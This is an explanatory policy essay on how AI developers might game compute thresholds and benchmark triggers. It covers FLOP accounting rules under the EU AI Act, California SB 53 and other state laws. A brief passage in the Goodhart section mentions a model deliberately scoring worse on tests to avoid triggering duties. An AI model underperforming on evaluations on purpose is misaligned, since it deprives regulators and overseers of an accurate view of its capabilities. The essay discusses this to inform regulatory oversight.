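# Gaming compute thresholds and benchmark triggers in the regulation of frontier AI

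## What compute thresholds and benchmark triggers are, and what counts as gaming them

A compute threshold is a legal rule that sorts artificial intelligence models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Developers of models above the threshold have certain safety duties, such as testing the model, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Most of these duties don't apply to models below it. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have enacted compute thresholds, and a US executive order used one before any of them did. A benchmark trigger instead applies a rule to a model once the model reaches a certain score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

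Compute thresholds and benchmark triggers are measurable conditions that impose a legal duty when met. They are only stand-ins for the danger that worries lawmakers, and developers have a financial interest in whether their models meet them. Gaming one means changing the measured quantity, or how it is counted, so that a model's legal status changes without a matching change in risk.

### Why laws use a trigger at all

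These laws are meant to keep AI models from helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out large automated cyberattacks, or escaping their developers' control. Only the most capable general-purpose models seem likely to cause these harms. Expert testing can show whether a particular model could, but it is slow and expensive, so lawmakers need a cheap way to decide which developers must do it.

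A high threshold on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, covers few developers because training costs rise with compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates the hardware cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and everything beyond the main run. Few university groups can afford that. In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI knew of 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

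A developer can also work out a model's training compute before training starts, because it has already fixed the size of the model and the amount of data. Test scores become available later, and user numbers later still. The timing matters for duties such as protecting a model from theft, which are of little use if they begin after release.

Regulators also want a measure that lawyers cannot argue about for years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls compute objective, quantifiable and verifiable after training, and Heim and Koessler add that the companies renting out the chips can check usage without seeing a developer's secrets. Both works acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for measuring compute. Heim and Koessler think the exact method hardly matters because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That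 is fair for a model far above the threshold, but for a model close to it, the method can decide whether the threshold's legal requirements apply.

### How to count training compute

Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for decimal numbers. These laws always count the total number of operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Even specialists confuse the total with the rate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of the US and EU rules, mistakenly describes the thresholds as operations per second.

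For the large language models that these laws mostly concern, a standard approximation gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many operations, which adds another four.

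Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer doubles the tokens to 30 trillion, the total rises to 1.26 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold. A model of this size crosses it at about 24 trillion tokens and would need about 238 trillion to reach the American thresholds of 10^26.

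One can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The 70-billion-parameter example therefore needs about 33,000 such chips for a week, and more in practice, since chips do not sustain their rated speed. The two methods can give different totals because hardware often repeats calculations to save memory, and so can perform more operations than the mathematics requires.

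Lawmakers must also decide where training ends. After the main run, called pre-training, developers usually train the model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler would leave all this later training out of the count. They reason that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and that developers repeat it so often that constant recounting would be a burden. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count later training, and the EU has its own detailed rules for doing so.

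### The lines in December 2026

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as a model with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, keeps that number and obliges the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model in nearly identical words, as a broadly trained general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 uses the same number.

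| Instrument | Compute line | Revenue test | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk; provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | In force |
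| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | Same | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also publish a framework | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Enacted; first duties in 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, set by decree alongside other conditions | None for these duties | Operator must assess and reduce risks over the system's life and prepare for incidents | In force |
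| *History:* US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 | None | Developers reported training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| *History:* California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 | None, but a test of training cost | Would have required safety protocols and the means to shut a model down | Vetoed September 2024 |

Two of the three American state laws do not bind anyone yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the date New York's law takes effect.

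The state laws apply two triggers in sequence. A company that uses enough compute becomes a "frontier developer", with fairly light duties, and if it also has enough revenue it becomes a "large" one, with heavier duties. The New York and Illinois texts add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, which stops a company from gaming the revenue trigger by training its model in a small subsidiary.

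The EU text also uses benchmarks. Compute only creates the presumption; the underlying test is whether a model has high impact capabilities, judged with "indicators and benchmarks". Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the compute figure as an initial threshold that officials should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. No law in the table sets a specific score on a named test.

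### A first filter, or a poor proxy

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute on three correlations. More training compute correlates with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions), a regularity researchers call a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at real tasks. Greater ability tends to go with greater risk, because a more capable model can do more damage if misused and more people come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler don't claim that any of these links is tight, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

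They conclude that a cheap, rough measure should trigger only fairly cheap duties: telling the regulator, testing the model and taking a few precautions. The tests then show which further safeguards the model needs, and a developer may drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Other fields use thresholds in a similar way. In American environmental regulation, a contaminant above a set concentration triggers a full risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union.

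They also argue that compute is hard to game. With a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker and therefore generally safer model. Benchmarks are easier to game because a developer might change a model's score on one test while barely changing its abilities. The argument about compute is sound if the architecture and algorithm stay fixed, but developers constantly change both.

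In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticizes the use of compute as a proxy for risk. She argues that the relationship between the two is uncertain and shifting, and that no government has explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. The law treats two models trained with equal compute alike, even if one has had thorough safety training and the other none. Hooker also shows that small models can outperform large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among models under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

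That evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so the totals are roughly 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. Its lower score is still evidence against treating compute as a measure of ability, but weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest. Second, she compared the models using a leaderboard, and developers can train a model to score well on a leaderboard.

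Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker judges the threshold as a way of mitigating risk, when its purpose is to choose whom to examine. The two sides disagree less about remedies than their tone suggests. Both want other measures alongside compute and expect the threshold to change.

I think the remaining disagreement is fairly described as one about errors, and a filter's two kinds of error are not equally easy to correct. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the tests that follow can show that it is harmless, and only some effort is wasted. If it misses a dangerous model, which is the kind of error gaming produces, no test follows and nothing in the filter itself reveals the mistake. The EU has a backstop, because the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 that has equivalent capabilities or impact. The New York and Illinois definitions have none, so a model under 10^26 is outside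 them.

### Goodhart's law and four ways past a line

Hooker also argues that a vaguely specified count is easy to manipulate. She quotes Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She gives the example of the Soviet five-year plan, which set targets for quantity and led to many goods so poor that people often threw them away immediately.

Goodhart's law can operate without bad faith, since selecting hard on any imperfect measure tends to weaken its link with what it is meant to measure. In the adversarial form, the party being measured knows the rule, wants a different outcome than the rule-maker does, and looks for the easiest way to change the number, which may leave the underlying property unchanged. The usual incentive is to raise the number, but under a compute threshold the developer gains from a low figure. A benchmark can create either incentive,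 depending on the clause. Developers have reason to score badly if a high score brings duties, but to score well if it shows that a model is safe.

A model can end up on the favourable side of a line in four ways that people often lump together.

*Training less.* The developer uses fewer operations with the same methods and gets a less able model. The threshold is working as intended. The result is a problem only very close to the threshold, where a 2% cut in operations removes a whole set of duties but barely reduces the model's ability. All fixed thresholds have this defect, including tax brackets and speed limits.

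*Counting differently.* The training run stays the same, but the reported number changes. Hooker gives the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. If such a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for any one token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 with all of them. The EU threshold lies between these figures. The lower one is closer to what the hardware does, so a developer who reports it is not cheating unless the rule requires the other. Hooker would count all the experts, since the model's performance depends on all of them. Definitions of model type raise the same problem. Executive Order 14110 had a stricter threshold, at 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological data, and Hooker pointed out that a developer could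 keep such data below half of the total so that the general threshold applied instead.

A developer can also reach the same ability by a route the threshold doesn't count, so that the reported compute is accurate but incomplete. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times the original compute. With such improvements, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example would perform like one trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, while its counted compute would barely change. (They add that larger models benefit from the same improvements, so the ranking may stay the same.) A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or use more computation each time someone runs the model (inference compute). *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to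 inference compute, though it still regards training thresholds as a useful pre-screen. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it, but also notes that the gains flatten out, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

A developer can train a model on a benchmark's questions or close copies of them, or tune it to the format of the test. This raises the score without improving the ability or safety that the score is supposed to indicate. Where a high score would bring duties, the opposite form of gaming is for a model to do worse on the test than it could.

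Only the last of these is suspect almost by definition. Training with less compute is compliance. Counting compute differently, or using routes that the count leaves out, may be gaming or ordinary engineering, and one can't tell which from the compute figure alone.

### Telling efficiency from intent

Developers would want to train with less compute even without regulation, because compute is expensive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. That drop is as large as the gap between the American thresholds and the European one, and it would happen without anyone trying to avoid regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this erosion of thresholds the most widely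 discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts". The distinction is fairly clear in concept but much harder to apply to a particular model. Two developers could each release a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, equally capable and equally dangerous. One found better data and saved money, while the other chose its methods because its lawyers had asked for a figure below 10^25. The gap in oversight would be the same in both cases, but the regulator's remedies would differ. The remedy for efficiency gains is to move the threshold, which the EU Act provides for. Deliberate avoidance might call for tighter definitions or for penalties, and a penalty would require proof of intent.

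The most direct proof of gaming would be a document, such as an email or planning memo, that gives the legal threshold as the reason for a technical choice. Regulators and courts can demand such documents, and employees sometimes disclose them. Without one, cost is probably the best clue. Efficiency makes a model cheaper to build or run, so there are grounds for suspicion when a developer takes a more expensive or clumsier route to the same ability and the only visible gain is a lower count. It would also be suggestive if a developer changed its counting method just after a law passed, or stopped a training run just short of the threshold when its own plans had the run going further.

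Outsiders could also look for bunching, as tax economists do when they check whether incomes pile up just below a bracket. If many models fall just under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and few fall just above it, the threshold is probably influencing decisions, though the pattern could not show whether developers used less compute or left some of it out of their count. There is little data for this so far. In mid-2025 there were 33 known models at or above the threshold, outsiders had to estimate the compute of many of them, and an error of a few tens of percent could put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

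## The European Union's 10^25 line and its rules for counting compute

How much a developer gains by reporting less compute depends on how the rules treat models above and below the threshold, and on how much freedom developers have in counting. The EU's AI Act sets out most of the procedure, but the rules for counting compute come mainly from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

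### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission treats the definition as a standard that rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until it is amended. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore be far from the most advanced and still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

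*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large training run starts. If the estimate is above the line, the two weeks begin then. A provider whose honest estimate is below the line, such as 9.8 × 10^24, doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it has to keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider arrived at it.

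A provider above the line can argue, in the same notification, that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, which should send actual or forecast benchmark results and preferably details of the architecture and training data. Officials then decide whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, and they consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. They will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because a model with good safeguards still has risks to manage. The provider's duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

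That makes rebuttal a poor way to gain time. But low benchmark scores help the provider's case, and the provider supplies the results, so it has a reason to test half-heartedly. The main check is that the Commission can reverse an exemption based on incomplete or misleading information. The provider must also notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

For models below the line, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Several of its criteria appear in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the kinds of input and output, and the training compute or stand-ins for it such as cost, duration and energy use. The annex also covers benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high market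 impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. A developer can't change most of these criteria by counting operations differently.

Designation applies only to general-purpose models, which the Commission identifies partly by a second, lower compute threshold. It normally regards a model as general-purpose if the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, gives the draft's figure as 10^22. The 10^23 threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be.

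Timing weakens designation as a remedy for gaming. A provider that crosses 10^25 and hides it must meet the extra duties from the moment it crossed, and the Commission can fine it. If a model actually stays below the line, for whatever reason, its provider must meet them only from the day the Commission informs it of the designation, and can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons. So the worst outcome for a developer that deliberately kept its model at 9 × 10^24 is that the duties apply later.

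The Commission also has to notice the model first. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, but the Act exempts many openly licensed models from this duty unless they are classified as posing systemic risk. An open model just under the threshold could therefore be among the least documented, although anyone can download and test it.

### Which computation counts

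*Recital 111* of the Act counts the compute used for all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in any case every operation that directly helps to update its parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

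Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, if that data is not publicly accessible. This includes the compute for samples they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

Counting discarded synthetic tokens can decide whether a model crosses the line. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. The earlier example, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training. If 3 trillion of those tokens were selected from 30 trillion generated by a model of the same size, generating all 30 trillion adds 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just over the line. If only the 3 trillion tokens the developer kept counted, the total would be about 6.7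 × 10^24.

Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on it. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but language models now also learn from their own attempts at problems.

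The Commission lists several kinds of computation that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses);
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training the parent model used in distillation;
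- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. If evaluations counted, a developer near the line would have a reason to test less. Repeated calculations don't make a model more capable, but excluding them can change the total considerably. When the hardware repeats the whole forward pass (the part of training in which the model makes its prediction), it performs about 8 operations per parameter per token, of which 6 count. A run in which the chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations then has a legal total of about 9.8 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 line.

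The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell it apart from other public text. Read literally, however, the exemption would let the developer in the example publish the 3 trillion tokens it kept and bring its total back down to 6.3 × 10^24 without changing the model. Doing so would give competitors an expensive dataset, which is probably enough to discourage most companies.

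Abandoned training runs are harder to classify. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP on a run, abandons it and then trains the released model with 8 × 10^24. If the engineers only learned from the first run what to avoid, its compute doesn't count, and the total is 8 × 10^24, below the line. If the developer started the second run from the first run's parameters, or merged the two models afterwards, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. If the developer used the abandoned model only to generate private training data, the compute used to generate the data counts, but the compute used to train the abandoned model does not. An outsider would need internal records to know which happened.

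The Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model, so a provider can't reset the compute count by renaming an updated model. The Commission has a separate rule for other companies that modify the model.

### Estimating the total from hardware

Providers may use any method of estimation if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. The European Commission describes two. One counts operations from the model's architecture, as the formula 6 × N × D does for ordinary language models. The other starts from the chips:

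C = N × L × H × U

In this formula N is the number of chips rather than parameters, L the duration in seconds, H the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieve on average. For 16,000 chips running for 60 days, with a peak of 10^15 (close to that of Nvidia's H100 chip for 16-bit numbers) and 40% utilisation:

16,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

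Utilisation in language model training is usually between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. It falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations can't start until others finish. That range gives a total between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25. The developer would have to assume an implausibly low utilisation of about 12% to get under the line.

With 5,000 chips, the same 60 days give 1.04 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation and 9.8 × 10^24 at 38%. An engineer could defend either forecast before the run starts. Once it is under way, the company can measure utilisation, and if the real figure takes the total over the line, it must notify within two weeks. A low forecast therefore only delays the duty to notify.

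Another kind of error comes from using a value of H that doesn't match the number format. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If 4,000 chips run for 60 days at 40% of their 8-bit peak, they perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A developer who keeps the 40% but enters the 16-bit peak gets 8.3 × 10^24, which is wrong. Comparing that result with an architecture-based estimate would reveal the mistake. Runs that mix formats leave more room for judgement. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed of the smallest format throughout, which may overstate the total.

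The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so switching to a lower-precision format does not lower the count. This fits the evidence Erben and colleagues describe, that models trained with 32-bit operations do only marginally better than models trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

For mixture-of-experts models, the architecture-based method counts the operations actually performed. Hooker asked whether to use active or total parameters, and the method appears to use active ones, which puts her 400-billion-parameter example below the threshold.

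The rules permit a 30% error in compute estimates, so a model with a reported total of 9.9 × 10^24 could have a true total of almost 1.3 × 10^25. Any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 could correspond to a true total above the line. The Commission introduced the margin because precise estimates are hard to make, especially in advance, and it requires providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. Providers may not subtract the margin from their best estimate, but the annex on counting has no rule for an estimate whose range straddles the threshold.

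The choice between methods matters about as much. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across the 23 models where both were possible. They propose requiring providers to report both estimates and using an average for the legal decision. That average is the geometric mean in the body of the study but the harmonic mean in its annex. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is slightly above 10^25 and the harmonic mean slightly below, so the choice of mean would determine whether the model crosses the line.

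The Commission asks for only one estimate, so a company does not have to work out a second. If it had both, it would struggle to present the lower one as its best judgement without an explanation.

Good-faith disagreements over utilisation, method or how to treat a failed run usually change a compute total by less than a factor of two. Leaving out whole categories of computation can change it more, depending on which accounting standard a regulator adopts.

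### Three ways of keeping the accounts

*Measuring Training Compute* sets out the recommendations of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents several leading AI developers. The Commission's rules and the proposal by Erben and colleagues resemble these recommendations in places, but the three differ on points that matter for gaming.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
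|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of numbers | All operations equal | All operations equal, including whole-number arithmetic | All operations equal |
| Discarded branches | Out, if only people learned from them | Out | Out |
| Private synthetic data | Generation counts, including rejected samples | No rule | Out if reusable; in if it depends on the model's current state |
| Combined models | Training of all reused or merged parameters counts | Everything counts if the parts undergo further training together | Merged models: shared base once, plus each model's own training. Reused parameters: largest single model only |
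| Training of reward models | Out | No rule | Mostly out |
| Method | Provider chooses | Depends on context | Both, then an average |
| Tolerance | 30% error overall | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | No detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% |

The clearest loophole is in the treatment of combined models. When a developer builds several trained models into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest single training total instead of the sum. A developer could then combine ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, using 9 × 10^25 FLOP in all, and the result would count as 9 × 10^24, below the line. They acknowledge that this could let developers hide computation, but defend the rule as practical because combining models mostly reuses existing abilities and nobody has shown the method to be common or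 efficient. The Commission instead adds the totals. That probably overstates the ability of some merged models, but developers can correct an overstatement through the rebuttal procedure, while nothing would require them to correct an understatement.

All three would leave out at least some abandoned experiments. The Forum's reason is that the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from discarded branches. This is true of the parameters but less true of the design, because developers learn from failed experiments how to train the next model better. Those lessons also improve the company's later models, and its competitors' models if the engineers publish or change jobs, so there is no obvious way to decide which model the compute should count towards. A rule that counted all of it towards the next release would also penalise companies for experimenting before committing to a large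 run.

The Commission counts more of the compute used to generate synthetic data than its experts advised. Erben and colleagues would count it only when the data is tied to the model in training, as with the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. They compare reusable synthetic data to a human-written dataset, whose production nobody counts, and note that auditors would struggle to find out which model wrote it. They acknowledge, however, that the recital explicitly names synthetic data generation. The Commission's rule is harder to check, but it keeps companies from lowering their count by shifting work from training to data production.

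The Commission left open a similar route through reward models and other auxiliary models. Nobody knows how to translate the training of a reward model into a share of the final model's ability. The compute involved can also be tiny. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented language model, Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of training on preferred and rejected answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including the reference model's compute. The original training took about 4 × 10^25. That round raised an average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. Counting all such compute would hardly have changed the total, so a regulator would have learned almost nothing about the improvement from it.

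The 20% tolerance that Erben and colleagues propose is harder to defend. By their own account, the Chinese company DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to training after the main run, and gained disproportionately in reasoning. A technique that a regulator would want to know about could therefore fall at or just under the cut-off. Under their proposal, the authority could still demand details, but it would have to know what to ask for. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act, and developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning.

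The Forum's narrow 5% tolerance applies to simplifications in the arithmetic, such as ignoring small parts of the network. The Forum also explicitly includes whole-number arithmetic, which is useful because the Act refers only to floating-point operations and some experimental networks replace most of these with simpler ones. Erben and colleagues suggest that for 1-bit networks the 6 in the usual formula might fall to 0.16. The 70-billion-parameter example would then count as 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^24. But they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the energy saving, which is not a count of operations, and the result is hard to reconcile with their own advice to ignore precision.

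The Forum's proposal is most generous to its members on reporting. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in each six-month period, and may use its own evaluation to decide which is best. As the Forum argues, testing every variant would be costly. But the variant with the highest general score may not be the most dangerous. A version tuned for laboratory biology could pose more danger than a better all-round assistant and still rank below it.

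### The rules in use

Lawmakers did not change the 10^25 figure when they amended the Act in 2026, although Erben and colleagues had advised raising it to 10^26 to keep the number of models manageable. The Commission also appears to have left its 2025 guidelines unchanged. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

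Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have published a list, and no dispute with a provider over a compute total seems to have become public. The absence of public disputes is only weak evidence that the counts are right, because providers below the line don't have to submit their counts, and without a list outsiders can't tell which companies have notified the Commission.

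Erben and colleagues suggest checking reported totals by comparing the two estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and using records from the cloud companies that rent out chips. They doubt that the Act gives officials clear authority to demand those records. They would also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Either an undercount or better training methods would produce that pattern, so it gives officials grounds to ask for the training logs but doesn't prove that anyone miscounted.

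## California's 10^26 line and the powerful models below it

California's threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, and its law has far fewer rules for determining whether a model exceeds it. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A foundation model is one with broad training data and general-purpose output that people can adapt to many different tasks. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

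The total is therefore cumulative. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a first training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model's total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the line. If the developer trains the next version from that model with another 2 × 10^25, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model, although no single run exceeded the threshold. As in the EU, renaming the new version doesn't restart the count. Whole-number arithmetic also counts, because the definition includes "integer" operations.

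But the definition has no counterpart to the EU's rules on synthetic data, abandoned experiments or margins of error. This could matter for reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts at a problem can take more computation than the later adjustments to its parameters. If the first run took 7 × 10^25 operations, the attempts 3.5 × 10^25 and the adjustments 5 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A developer who left out the attempts would report 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 line. Counting all three is the more natural reading of the statute, but the definition doesn't settle the point.

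### Duties of companies and duties for models

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a frontier model or starts to train one, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates also passed the $500 million revenue test in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties depend on both the company and the model:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
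| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers; large ones add a summary of their risk assessments | Each new frontier model |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | Frontier models the company uses itself |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
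| Give employees an internal channel for warnings | Large frontier developers | The company's activities |

The reporting schedules come from *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation.

Crossing the line with one model changes a company's status but not that of its other models. For example, a company with $2 billion in revenue, one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and three trained with 8 × 10^25 each would be a large frontier developer, but its framework and public transparency reports would have to cover only the biggest model. The three smaller models may be newer and, thanks to better training methods, better at finding flaws in software. If one of them caused a death, SB 53 would not oblige the company to report it. Without the biggest model, the company would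 have no duties under the Act, whatever its revenue.

Even the channel for employees' warnings covers only dangers from the company's activities that result from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a risk involving a frontier model.

Legislators chose this scope deliberately. The California State Assembly's analysis describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, and focused on developers of the most powerful and expensive models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the law aims to cover the models most likely to cause catastrophes while sparing small companies and less capable systems. Outside analysts thought at the time that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other large developers' models to do so soon. The scope makes sense as long as a company's most dangerous models are also the ones that took the most computation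 to train.

### Anthropic's figures from December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that some of the totals were well below that figure and that McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same statement in a post on the company's website that day, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

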